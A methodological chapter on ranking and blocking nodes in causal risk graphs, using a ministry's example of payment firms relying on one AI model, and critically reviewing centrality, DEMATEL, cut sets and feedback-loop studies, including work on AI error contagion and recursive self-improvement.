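The ministry can afford only one of its three measures, so it wants to know which node in the graph matters most. Several methods can calculate this, but they give different answers for the same eight nodes and eleven arrows because they define "matters most" differently. It can mean having many neighbours, lying between other nodes, influencing influential nodes, or being impossible to bypass.

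### Ranking nodes by their position

A centrality is a number that ranks a node by its position in the graph. The simplest is degree, the number of arrows that touch a node. If a(i, j) is 1 when an arrow runs from node i to node j and 0 otherwise, then

degree(i) = Σ [a(i, j) + a(j, i)]

where the sum runs over all other nodes j. Degree tells an analyst how many direct relationships a node has. It is often worth counting incoming and outgoing arrows separately. H, for example, has two incoming arrows and no outgoing ones, so it causes nothing in this graph.

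Betweenness also takes in nodes that are further away. For every ordered pair of other nodes, the analyst finds the shortest paths from the first to the second and records what share of them run through the node in question:

betweenness(i) = Σ g(j, k, i) / g(j, k)

Here g(j, k) is the number of shortest paths from j to k, and g(j, k, i) is the number of those that pass through i. Two shortest paths lead from M to H, one through F and one through S, so F and S each get half a point for that pair. Betweenness shows which nodes an influence would pass through if it always took the route with the fewest arrows.

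Eigenvector centrality gives a node a high score if it is connected to other nodes with high scores. In the version used here, only outgoing arrows count:

x(i) = (1/λ) Σ a(i, j) x(j)

The constant λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of a(i, j) values, about 1.325 in the example, and it allows all eight equations to hold at once. M points to F and S, whose scores of 0.57 and 0.75 add up to 1.32, and dividing by λ gives M a score of 1. This version identifies nodes that influence other influential nodes. If the analyst counted incoming arrows instead, H would come first, because many influences end there.

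| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, simultaneous failure | 4 | 21.5 | 0.57 |
| R, pressure to release | 3 | 19 | 1.00 |
| G, regulatory scrutiny | 2 | 18 | 0.75 |
| M, reliance on the model | 4 | 15 | 1.00 |
| D, undetected flaw | 2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| T, testing cut short | 2 | 5 | 0.32 |
| S, loss of trained staff | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| H, prolonged loss of service | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

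The seven nodes other than F form 42 ordered pairs, so F's betweenness of 21.5 means it carries about half of all possible connections. Some software divides by 42 and reports 0.51, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

G ranks third even though it is the only node that restrains the risk. Betweenness ignores signs, so a path from a failure through the regulator to a calmer developer counts as much as one that leads to disaster. R's score has the same problem, because its only incoming arrow is the negative one from G and every path through R therefore includes that arrow. An official who read the ranking as a list of targets would try to remove regulatory scrutiny before addressing reliance on the model.

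### Adding up influence with DEMATEL

The calculations so far treat all arrows as equally strong. DEMATEL (Decision-Making Trial and Evaluation Laboratory) uses experts' estimates of each arrow's strength and adds up influence along routes of any length. Fontela and Gabus developed the method in 1974, according to *Understanding security challenges in the software supply chain through causal relationships* (2026).

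*Analysis of Internet of Things Implementation Barriers in the Cold Supply Chain* (Ahmad, Islam and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. Experts score the direct influence of each factor on every other factor from 0 (none) to 4 (very high), which takes 156 scores for 13 factors. The analyst averages the experts' scores and puts the averages in a table with one row and one column per factor. Ahmad and colleagues surveyed 30 experts but averaged only 12 answers to each question, which they selected as reasonable, so the averages depend partly on the researchers' judgment.

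Next, the analyst scales the table. In *Study on the Identification of Financial Risk Path Under the Digital Transformation*, Dong (2023) divides every score by the largest row total. Other versions of the method also use column totals. Suppose the experts in the example gave all eleven arrows a 4 and every other pair a 0. No node has more than two outgoing arrows, so the largest row total would be 8 and each arrow would get a strength of 0.5. The scaled table is called X.

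Multiplying X by itself gives the influence that travels along two arrows. R acts on F through M with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The route through T and D has three arrows and adds 0.125. A route that goes from M to S and back before it reaches F has four arrows and adds 0.0625. The total influence is the sum over routes of every length:

X + X² + X³ + … = X(I − X)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula is the matrix version of the rule that ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. It works only if the powers of X shrink towards zero. Scaling by the largest row total usually ensures this, but not, for example, when all the row totals are equal.

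In the total-influence matrix, a node's row total is the influence it gives and its column total is the influence it receives. The sum of the two totals is the node's prominence, and the row total minus the column total is its relation. DEMATEL classes a node as a cause if its relation is positive and as an effect if its relation is negative.

| Node | Influence given | Influence received | Prominence | Relation |
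|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3.39 | 2.65 | 6.04 | +0.74 |
| F | 2.08 | 2.88 | 4.96 | −0.80 |
| R | 3.33 | 1.47 | 4.80 | +1.86 |
| S | 2.69 | 1.82 | 4.52 | +0.87 |
| G | 2.16 | 1.94 | 4.11 | +0.22 |
| H | 0.00 | 3.35 | 3.35 | −3.35 |
| D | 1.54 | 1.12 | 2.66 | +0.42 |
| T | 1.27 | 1.24 | 2.51 | +0.04 |

M now ranks first. S rises from seventh to fourth because it acts on M, and DEMATEL also counts M's onward effects. G is still a "cause" like any other, since a scale from 0 to 4 cannot represent an influence that reduces something. T ranks last, below the harm itself.

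The labels "cause" and "effect" can also imply a clearer distinction than the numbers support. T is a cause by a margin of 0.04. In a table of obstacles to AI use in healthcare, *Evaluating AI adoption challenges in healthcare using a Multi-Criteria Decision-Making approach* (2026) classes leadership and strategic alignment as an effect, with a prominence of 6.28 and a relation of −0.12, which means it gives 3.08 units of influence and receives 3.20. A slightly different group of experts could easily have classed it as a cause.

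Many DEMATEL studies end with a map that shows only the influences above some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues set the threshold at the average entry of the total-influence matrix. *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study the Barriers to the Adoption* (2019), on autonomous vehicles, used the average plus one standard deviation, which left 17 influences that formed ten feedback loops. A lower threshold would have kept at least as many influences and possibly more loops. Such a map can also contain arrows that no expert proposed. In the example, the average entry is 0.26 and the total influence of R on F is at least 0.44, so the map would show an arrow from R to F. That arrow is wrong under the example's definition, because R acts on F only through other nodes.

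Even the conversion of words into numbers can change the ranking of factors. "Fuzzy" versions of DEMATEL represent a judgment such as "low influence" by a range of values with varying degrees of membership. *Defuzzify firstly or finally* (2014) gives an example with five factors and one expert in which the ordinary and fuzzy versions rank the factors differently.

*Navigating ethical minefields* (2025) applied a related version, which represents each judgment as an interval, to 14 risks of generative AI. Fifteen developers, 15 users and 15 policymakers judged how strongly each risk influences the others, and the study produced a separate matrix for each group. According to the study's text, toxic output and improper use of the model ranked high for all three groups, and developers saw toxic output as the most influential risk. The developers' matrix does not support this last claim, because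 its row for adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave, sums to 3.03, while its row for toxic output sums to 2.12. The column for adversarial prompts sums to 3.32, which is more than their row, so DEMATEL's rule would classify them as an effect of the other risks. This is an odd result, since attackers use such prompts deliberately.

The study's finding that the groups broadly agree about hardware vulnerabilities is also open to doubt. It is based on a measure of distance between the groups' views, but these vulnerabilities have 1.96 units of influence over other risks in the developers' matrix and only 0.34 in the users' matrix. The study did not measure or simulate how one risk sets off another, which it lists as a limitation. Its matrices record what 45 people believe about the connections, and readers should add up the rows before using a ranking from them.

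### Blocking every route

The ministry ultimately wants to prevent a long loss of card payments, and a high rank does not tell it whether acting on a node would do that. Cut sets address this more directly. A cut set is a set of nodes whose removal blocks every pathway from a given source to a given harm, and it is minimal if none of its nodes is superfluous. (Engineers who work with fault trees use the same term for a set of events that together are enough to cause the accident, which is nearly the opposite.)

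Suppose first that any one cause is enough for each node to occur. Three paths lead from R to H, one through T, D and F, one through M and F, and one through M and S. No node between R and H lies on all three, so the ministry would have to block at least two. Removing F leaves the path through M and S, and removing M leaves the path through T and D. The minimal cut sets are {M, T}, {M, D}, {M, F} and {F, S}. Of the ministry's three measures, longer testing and moving firms to another model are the only two that would together block every path. If the ministry combined staff training with either of the others, a failure could still reach H through F.

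Now suppose, as the example normally does, that F needs both D and M and that H needs both F and S. A prolonged loss then requires a flaw, reliance on the model and a shortage of trained staff at the same time. Blocking any one of T, D, M, F or S prevents that loss, so each of the ministry's measures would work alone. Under the previous assumption, no single measure could work, even though the arrows are the same.

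The ministry may be sure of one rule and unsure of the other, so the two mixed cases matter as well:

| F occurs if there is | H occurs if there is | Minimal cut sets between R and H |
|---|---|---|
| D or M | F or S | {M, T}, {M, D}, {M, F}, {F, S} |
| D and M | F or S | {M}, {T, S}, {D, S}, {F, S} |
| D or M | F and S | {M}, {F}, {S} |
| D and M | F and S | {T}, {D}, {M}, {F}, {S} |

M is enough on its own in three of the four cases and T in only one, so moving firms to another model would be the safest choice if the ministry didn't know the rules and all measures cost the same. If it could find out one thing first, it should ask whether firms with trained staff could keep payments going by hand. If they could, H would need both F and S, and training would work whatever the rule at F.

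The centralities are the same in all four rows because they depend only on the arrows, which do not change with the rules. Under the example's usual rules, T, D and S can each prevent the harm on its own, although they rank sixth, fifth and seventh by betweenness.

Cut sets are also limited because they treat a node as either blocked or not. Longer testing, for example, would catch more flaws but not all of them. A measure that halves the chance of a flaw may be very useful, but it doesn't count as blocking the node, and comparing partial measures requires probabilities.

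### Is a central node an influential one?

Researchers in other fields have used centrality to choose where to intervene. Psychologists, for example, may treat symptoms of depression as nodes and hope that relieving the most central symptom will do the most to relieve the others. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, tested the assumption behind this approach on simulated networks in which they knew every causal effect.

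They generated random directed graphs with 10 to 50 nodes and no loops. Each node's value was a weighted sum of its direct causes' values, plus random noise. They drew 5,000 observations from each graph and, using only these data and not the arrows, estimated an undirected network. A link in this network means that two variables remain associated when all the others are held fixed. They calculated five centralities on the network, including degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, and compared them with each node's true causal effect. They measured this effect by how much the joint behaviour of the variables would change if they cut all of the node's outgoing arrows. They repeated each set-up 500 times.

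The rank correlation between centrality and causal effect averaged between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. In graphs of 30 or more nodes, it fell as density increased and eventually became negative. In most set-ups, the most central node was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to have the largest causal effect. Eigenvector centrality was the exception, since its correlation with causal effect rose steeply with density and it was better at identifying the node with the largest effect. But this advantage depended on the arrows' strengths. The steep rise disappeared when Dablander and Hinne drew the strengths from a distribution with an average of zero instead of 0.3.

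Their explanation starts with the missing arrowheads, without which a node that influences many others looks the same as one that many others influence. The undirected network also links the causes of a shared effect. In the example, D and M would become neighbours because both act on F. If a researcher knows that the firms failed together, learning that the model had no flaw makes some other explanation more likely, so D and M are associated once F is known. These links raise the degree of nodes that share an effect, even if their own influence is small. Nodes at the end of the causal order tend to have many causes in a dense graph, so the extra links raise their degree the most.

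Dablander and Hinne did not calculate centralities on the true directed graphs, so their figures should not be applied to a pathway graph like the ministry's, which already has arrows. Their graphs also had no loops, and they measured a node's effect on its neighbours in general, while the ministry cares about one harm. But knowing the directions solves only part of the problem with centrality. The ministry's graph has the right arrows by assumption, and betweenness still ranks the regulator third and ignores the difference between AND and OR.

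Two related objections apply even when the links have arrows. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* (2020) points out that the common centrality measures come from the study of social networks and treat all nodes as interchangeable. Insomnia and suicidal thoughts are both symptoms of depression, but a doctor would not consider them equivalent just because they had the same number of links. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* (2023) defines a person's influence as the change in everyone's outcomes when somebody intervenes on that person. Influence in this sense matches a centrality measure only under particular assumptions, which an analyst would have to defend for the network in question.

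If the analyst has estimates of causal strength, it makes more sense to use them. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (2026) multiplies the coefficients along each path that leads to depressive symptoms and lists the ten strongest paths. This method ranks pathways by the size of their effect and keeps the sign of negative coefficients. It would still mislead the ministry, because multiplying along one path at a time assumes that each path can act alone, which an AND condition rules out.

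Centrality is still useful for screening, particularly when a graph has a hundred nodes and nobody knows the strengths of the arrows. A node with high betweenness is a good place to start checking evidence, because a wrong arrow there would affect many paths. High betweenness may also reveal a flaw in the graph, such as a vaguely named node that joins unrelated pathways.

The analyst can make the screening more relevant by removing the negative arrows and counting only paths from a source of risk to a harm. In the example, that leaves one pair, R and H. M scores 1, F and S score 0.5 each, and G drops out. But T and D score zero because the route through them is one arrow longer than the other two. The analyst can therefore use a screening list to find nodes to look at, but not to rule out the rest.

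### What a measure costs and who can take it

F, the simultaneous failure of the firms, has the highest betweenness, but the ministry can affect it only through its causes. R is hardly easier to influence, since the developer sets the release date and may be in another country. A graph doesn't show how easily a node can be influenced unless the analyst adds that information, for example by noting beside each node who could act on it, how long that would take and how much it would cost.

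Costs can change the best choice even when everyone agrees on the graph. Suppose longer testing costs 4 million, training staff costs 12 million and moving firms to another model costs 30 million, and suppose each measure fully blocks its node. The cheapest cut sets that the ministry could put into practice are then as follows:

- If F and H each need only one cause, the ministry has to pay for testing and moving firms, at 34 million.
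- If F needs both causes and H needs only one, testing and training together cost 16 million, while moving firms alone costs 30 million.
- If F needs only one cause and H needs both, training alone is enough, at 12 million.
- If F and H each need both causes, testing alone is enough, at 4 million.

In the second case, blocking two nodes is cheaper than blocking one, so the smallest cut set is not the cheapest. But if the ministry can pay for only one measure, it has to choose the expensive one, because neither cheaper measure would work alone. On larger graphs where any single cause is enough to produce an effect, standard algorithms find the cheapest cut set quickly. If the graph mixes AND and OR conditions, the search can take far longer.

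Feasibility also depends on how the analyst defined the nodes. M counts as present when at least half of the payment firms use the model for most transactions. If 70 percent use it now, the ministry has to move more than 20 percent of all firms to another model to remove M from the graph. Moving 15 percent would cost money without changing the cut sets, although it would reduce the number of firms that fail together. An analyst who expects small measures to help should replace M with a quantity or split it into several levels.

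### Ranking risks by who names them

Centrality can also rank people. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) use it to choose among risks that simulated stakeholders suggest. They apply it to the message graph described earlier, in which language models play the stakeholders and pass ideas to one another. They built the graph for one case, an AI companion chatbot.

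The procedure starts with five roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A language model playing each role suggests other people whom the chatbot affects or who have influence over it, and those roles suggest more. An arrow runs from one stakeholder to another if the first suggested the second. After the simulated stakeholders have named their risks, each risk gets a score:

score(risk) = Σ centrality(s)

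The sum covers every stakeholder s who named the risk. If betweenness is the centrality measure, a risk scores highly when the stakeholders who named it connect groups that would otherwise have little contact.

Zhou and colleagues judged the results using 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in workshops, with ratings from five outside experts. Both scores below are on a five-point scale. The combined score covers plausibility, likelihood, severity, usability and how specific the risk is to the chatbot.

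| Method | Combined score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One language model | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several agents without a designed network | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Small-world network, ranked by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Small-world network, ranked by closeness | 3.96 | 3.02 |
| Small-world network, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |

A small-world network has tightly connected groups with a few links between them. Closeness measures how near a node is to all the others. Ranking by betweenness gave the most novel risks. For example, unhealthy reliance on the chatbot, named by a simulated parent, got the top novelty rating, while a product manager's worry about compatibility with existing infrastructure got the lowest.

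Most of the gain, however, came from having more stakeholders. With only the original five roles, the same network and betweenness ranking reached a novelty of 2.36, hardly better than one language model. Letting the roles suggest others raised it to 3.48. Switching from degree to betweenness in the expanded network added only 0.30 points. The ratings also cover only simulated risks that matched something the practitioners had said, and 108 of the 244 human risks had such a match. A simulated risk that no practitioner had mentioned could not receive a score, though it might have been the most novel.

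A second test involved 40 young chatbot users in 11 teams, who mapped the consequences of the technology in three layers. Six teams started from a list of risks produced by the network, and five started from the practitioners' list. Teams using the network's list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference lay in the second and third layers. This is encouraging for the network's list as a prompt, but the number of risks a team names does not measure how serious they are. The two lists also differed in source as well as ranking, so the test cannot show that centrality made the difference.

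The score depends on who named a risk, in this case simulated people, and not on the risk's causes or effects. In the ministry's example, if a simulated shopkeeper who connects customers with banks mentioned the loss of trained staff (S), S would move up the list even though no arrow in the pathway graph had changed. A risk can also score high because many stakeholders with low centrality named it. Five stakeholders with a centrality of 0.1 each would outweigh one with 0.4.

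Zhou and colleagues describe choosing a centrality measure as a choice of values, because degree favours widely recognised risks and betweenness favours concerns that cross group boundaries. They intend the tool as preparation for workshops with real people and warn against giving its output to regulators as evidence of what stakeholders think. The ministry could use such a list to look for nodes missing from its graph. It would then have to add arrows and evidence for those nodes, as for any others.

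## Finding feedback loops and measuring their strength

Cut sets show where the ministry can block a pathway, but not whether a small change will fade or keep growing, which depends on the feedback loops. If the payment firms' reliance on the model and their loss of trained staff each increase the other, a slight increase in either could stay slight or become large. To predict which, an analyst has to find the loops, work out which ones amplify a change, and estimate how strong and how slow they are.

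### Finding the loops

An analyst can find the loops in an eight-node graph by eye but needs an algorithm for one with a hundred nodes. The analyst usually starts by finding the strongly connected components, groups of nodes where each node can reach every other by following the arrows. Every loop lies inside one component, so the analyst can ignore the arrows between components.

Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds the components in one pass. It follows the arrows from a starting node as far as they go, numbers the nodes in the order it reaches them, and records how far back along its route each node leads. Starting at R in the example, it goes through T, D and F to H, which has no outgoing arrows and so forms its own component. It then goes from F to G and back to R, and later reaches M and S, which also lead back to R through F. The example therefore has one component of seven nodes,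 plus H. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows.

The next step is to list the simple loops, which pass through no node twice. Donald Johnson's 1975 algorithm extends a path from one node until it returns to that node, then backs up and tries other routes, marking dead ends to avoid searching them repeatedly. Once it has all the loops through that node, it removes the node and starts again on the rest. The example has three loops:

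- M→S→M
- R→M→F→G→R
- R→T→D→F→G→R

Johnson's algorithm takes little time per loop, but a dense graph can have an enormous number of loops. If every node has an arrow to every other, any group of nodes in any circular order forms a loop. Eight nodes then have 16,064 loops, and 25 nodes have more than 10²⁴. Most hand-drawn graphs are far sparser, but a DEMATEL survey, in which respondents rate every pair of factors, can produce a nearly complete graph. The analyst can then list only the short loops, drop the weakest arrows, or use a test that does not require listing the loops.

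A loop's sign is the product of its arrows' signs, so a loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative arrows and balancing if it has an odd number. M→S→M has two positive arrows, so it is reinforcing. The other two loops each contain one negative arrow, G→R, so they are balancing.

Both balancing loops depend on G→R, the arrow whose sign is open to dispute. If that sign were positive, all three loops would be reinforcing. Both balancing loops also pass through F, so the regulator restrains the developer only after the firms have failed.

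### Gain and delay

Many accounts of AI risk identify loops and their direction without estimating their strength. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks, which arise as AI and society change each other, into three related categories: earlier causes in social structures, earlier causes in AI systems, and "deleterious feedback loops". Kilian argues that these dynamics can destabilise trust, shift power and erode people's ability to make decisions. To study them, he proposes scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises. Kasirzadeh also identifies a loop between surveillance and resistance, and its direction, without estimating its strength.

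Such work helps an analyst decide which arrows to draw. It does not show how much distrust a given increase in AI use would cause, how much that distrust would change later AI use, or how long each step would take. Even choosing a scale can be difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki, for example, define a gap between the capabilities of AI systems and society's capacity to control them, but concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

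A feedback loop's strength is its gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a small change. To calculate the gain, the analyst treats each node as a quantity and gives each arrow a strength, defined here as the percentage change in its target for a 1 percent change in its source. The gain is the product of these strengths.

Suppose M→S has a strength of 0.8 and S→M a strength of 0.9, so that the loop gain is 0.72. If reliance on the model rises by 1 percent, the loss of trained staff rises by 0.8 percent, which raises reliance by a further 0.72 percent. The next trip adds 0.52 percent and the one after that 0.37. If none of these increases reverses, the total approaches

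1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + 0.72³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6 percent

The initial change grows to about 3.6 times its original size and stops. With strengths of 1.1 and 0.95, the gain is 1.045, so each trip around the loop adds more than the one before. Growth continues until something limits it, such as every firm already using the model for everything.

The result is sensitive to errors in the strengths, especially when the gain is close to 1. If the true values of 0.8 and 0.9 could each be 10 percent higher or lower, the gain would lie between 0.58 and 0.87, and the initial change could grow to between 2.4 and 7.8 times its size. A change of units, such as counting untrained staff in people instead of percentages, would change the strengths of both arrows, but the changes would cancel in the product.

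An AND condition makes the strength of an arrow depend on other nodes. For example, while the model has no flaw, a rise in reliance does not affect F, so the loop R→M→F→G→R has a gain of zero. An analyst who measured the loop during such a period would wrongly conclude that it did not exist.

Delay determines how fast a change grows. If firms take two years to lose their trained staff and another year to increase their reliance in response, one trip around the loop takes three years. With a gain of 1.045, the amount added on each trip doubles after about 16 trips, or 47 years. In a loop between two trading programs with the same gain and a trip time of one second, it would double in about 16 seconds.

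In a balancing loop, delay can cause a correction to overshoot. With a gain of −0.5, a change of 1 leads to a correction of −0.5, then one of +0.25, and the total settles at two thirds of the initial change. With a gain of −1.2, each correction is larger than the last, so the swings grow. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) derives cycles without outside shocks from delayed negative feedback in a model of economic growth, where a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas harder to produce. However, the paper rules out a two-period cycle when this feedback is weak, with an elasticity between −1 and 0.

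The ministry could see something similar if an inquiry took two years. The developer would slow down long after the failure, the regulator would close the inquiry because nothing had gone wrong recently, and the pressure to release would return.

### Many loops at once

Reinforcing loops that share a node can together amplify a change that would fade in each loop alone. Suppose wide use lets the developer lower its price, and the lower price attracts more firms. The arrows from reliance to price and from price to reliance are both negative, so the loop is reinforcing. If its gain is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in reliance now leads to a further rise of 0.72 percent through the loss of staff and 0.5 percent through the price. The total is 1.22 percent per round, so reliance keeps growing.

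For a larger graph, the analyst puts the strengths of all the arrows into a table W, with a row and a column for each node. If x is the list of current changes in the nodes, then

x(next step) = W x(now)

where one step carries a change along one arrow. An eigenvalue of W is a number λ for which some pattern of changes satisfies Wx = λx, so that one step multiplies the whole pattern by λ. If the largest eigenvalue in absolute value is below 1, every change dies away. If it is above 1, at least one pattern grows. In the case with the price, λ² = 1.22, so λ is about 1.10 per step, and a round takes two steps. This test takes in every loop without listing any of them.

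The same calculation can show whether a balancing loop is strong enough to stop growth. Suppose M→S→M has a gain of 1.045 and R→M→F→G→R has a gain of −0.2, ignoring the loop through testing. The largest eigenvalue falls from 1.02 to 0.89, so scrutiny would stop the growth. This works because the two loops share M. If scrutiny affected only testing, it would act through R→T→D→F→G→R, which shares no node with M→S→M, so the firms' reliance would keep growing however careful the developer became.

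The threshold of 1 applies when W turns the changes at one step into the changes at the next. *Technology networks* (2017) uses a continuous-time model with a table of zeros and ones, in which activity in one technological field adds directly to the growth rate of others. In this model, an eigenvalue above 0 is enough for exponential growth. Such an eigenvalue also means that the graph has at least one loop, because the largest eigenvalue of a graph without loops is zero.

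### When a method does not allow loops

Fault trees and Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so an analyst has to remove any loops from the graph before using either method. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest way to remove loops is to delete arrows. In the example, deleting S→M and G→R removes them all. Without S→M, however, the graph understates the risk, because a 1 percent rise in reliance stays at 1 percent instead of growing to 3.6 percent. Deleting G→R makes the graph overstate the risk, because nothing then restrains the developer.

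The analyst can also merge nodes. Merging all the nodes of a strongly connected component always removes its loops, but in the example it would leave only two nodes, H and one that combines all the others. Merging only M and S would remove the reinforcing loop, but the ministry needs to keep those two separate.

Unrolling the graph, or repeating it over time, keeps more of the information. Each node gets a copy for every year, and at least one arrow in each loop runs from one year's copy to the next. If M→S and G→R cross the years, as in the dated version of the example, five years require 40 nodes and 53 arrows. The graph shows only the trips around a loop that fit within the years it covers. By the fifth year, a gain of 0.72 has multiplied the initial change by 2.9 and a gain of 1.045 has multiplied it by 5.5. A reader can't tell from these multipliers alone that the first process is nearly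 finished and the second will not stop by itself.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scoring framework for AI agents in financial institutions that requires a graph without loops. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. Each agent has an inherent risk score:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool access

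Impact is scored from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tool access score depends on how many tools the agent has and what they can do, and is capped at 20. The maximum overall score is 38. An agent that executes trades, with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 5 and a tool score of 13, gets 35.2. The framework then adds 15 points for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. Separately, an agent that passes its own test is still blocked, and has to stop, if any agent upstream has failed or is blocked.

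In a simulation with 17 agents and 15 arrows, Narayanan and Nagaraj made the trading agent fail. The simulation's rule blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. One of the six sends alerts when the bank breaches a limit. Its score rose from an inherent 16.4 to 36.4 because one agent upstream of it had failed and another was blocked.

Because the graph has no loops, the framework can determine each agent's status after those of all the agents upstream. In a loop, every agent is upstream of itself, so this order is impossible. If two agents check each other's work and neither has failed, the blocking rule allows both to run, but it also allows each to block the other. Blocking exactly those agents that have a failed agent upstream would avoid this ambiguity. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this rule gives the same result as theirs on a graph without loops.

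The paper's own remedy is to unroll the loops, with a copy of each agent for every round up to a fixed maximum. This makes the severity score depend on the maximum. For example, if an agent feeds its output back to itself, fails in the first round and counts as blocked in every later one, its second copy has a penalty of 15 points. Its tenth copy has one failed and eight blocked copies upstream, for a penalty of 55, more than any agent's inherent score. The simulated graph had no loops, so the simulation did not test the remedy.

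The arrows also aren't weighted by strength. Developers often build a loop so that an agent can correct its mistakes, but in this framework an upstream failure can only raise the score, whether the loop reduces errors or multiplies them.

### AI errors that return as training data

People repeat what AI systems tell them, and developers train new systems on what people write. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop mathematically. Each person in the model receives information from other people and from AI. In the long run, the behaviour of the whole network depends on two quantities: the average error in society, e, and the error in AI output, q. From one round to the next, they change as follows:

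e(next) = m e + b q

q(next) = (1 − γ) e + γ q

Here m is the share of society's error that survives through conversation between people, and b is the share of the AI's error that enters society. γ is the weight of older data in retraining. Bos and Bosi build m and b from simpler parameters:

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α

b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ)

People get a share μ of their information from AI. Checking and forgetting remove a share δ of errors in each round, resharing multiplies errors among people by α, and a regulator's filter removes a share κ of the AI's errors before they spread.

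These equations contain three loops. Society's error feeds back into itself with a gain of m, the AI's error does the same with a gain of γ, and the loop through both has a gain of b(1 − γ). Suppose α = 1.3, δ = 0.1, μ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, with no filtering. The three gains are 0.585, 0.5 and 0.225, all well below 1. But the system's largest eigenvalue is about 1.02, so errors grow by about 2 percent per round.

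The threshold is m + b = 1. γ does not appear in it, because retraining on older data changes how fast errors grow or shrink but not which of the two they do. Setting m + b = 1 and solving for κ gives the minimum filtering that prevents growth. With the same values of α and δ, it depends on the use of AI like this:

| Share of information from AI | Minimum share of AI errors to filter out |
|---|---|
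| 10% | Even complete filtering is not enough |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 70% | None |

In this example, society needs less filtering as it relies more on AI. Bos and Bosi draw the opposite conclusion for networks that would be stable without AI, those where α(1 − δ) is below 1. In that case their formula does increase with the use of AI, but it stays below zero, so no filtering is required. This is because m is less than 1 − μ and b is less than μ, which keeps their sum below 1, so adding AI never destabilises a stable network in these equations.

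This follows from assuming that the AI's new error is a weighted average of its old error and society's. Under that assumption, retraining never amplifies errors. Only resharing among people does, and people reshare less information as AI replaces conversation. If retraining instead exaggerated the errors in its data, for example because a model repeated common misconceptions more often than people do, more use of AI could make the system unstable. Measuring how retraining changes the error rate would therefore do more to settle the policy question than refining the network.

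The model's structural results depend less on that assumption. When people listen mainly to others like themselves, local errors last longer, although the threshold stays the same, so a system can pass the eigenvalue test and still hold pockets of error for a long time. The equations are also approximations for small errors, so they can indicate that errors will start to grow but not how far.

### AI that speeds up AI research

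The most developed attempt to measure a feedback loop is for the one in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw this loop as a graph whose arrows are elasticities, the same percentage strengths as in the payment example. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability.

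Efficiency affects its own rate of improvement in two ways. Past discoveries directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and in most industries harder. Efficiency also raises the capability of AI systems, which then help with research. The strength of this second loop is the product of two elasticities, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research progress. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency rises, even with a fixed number of researchers and amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

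Below their threshold of 1, progress continues, but at a falling percentage rate. This differs from the payment example, where a gain below 1 meant that reliance stopped growing.

To estimate the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The first factor is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. A similar comparison is the conventional way to infer from history whether the loop would explode once AI can fully automate research, according to Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a ratio of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines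 results from many benchmarks, and estimate the third factor at 6.5 from the relationship between the index and computing power. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The estimate of the actual effect is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9 percent per point, so the product of the three factors is about 0.6. On this estimate, the loop does not yet sustain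 an acceleration.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an exaggeration, and it comes from a different model than the 16 points do. But 9 percent is an average, and they expect the effect per point to increase. If the whole gain had come from the last eight points, the effect per point would be about twice as large and exceed the threshold.

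The first factor matters just as much. One estimate of algorithmic progress listed in the paper has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, so the same 9 percent would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months.

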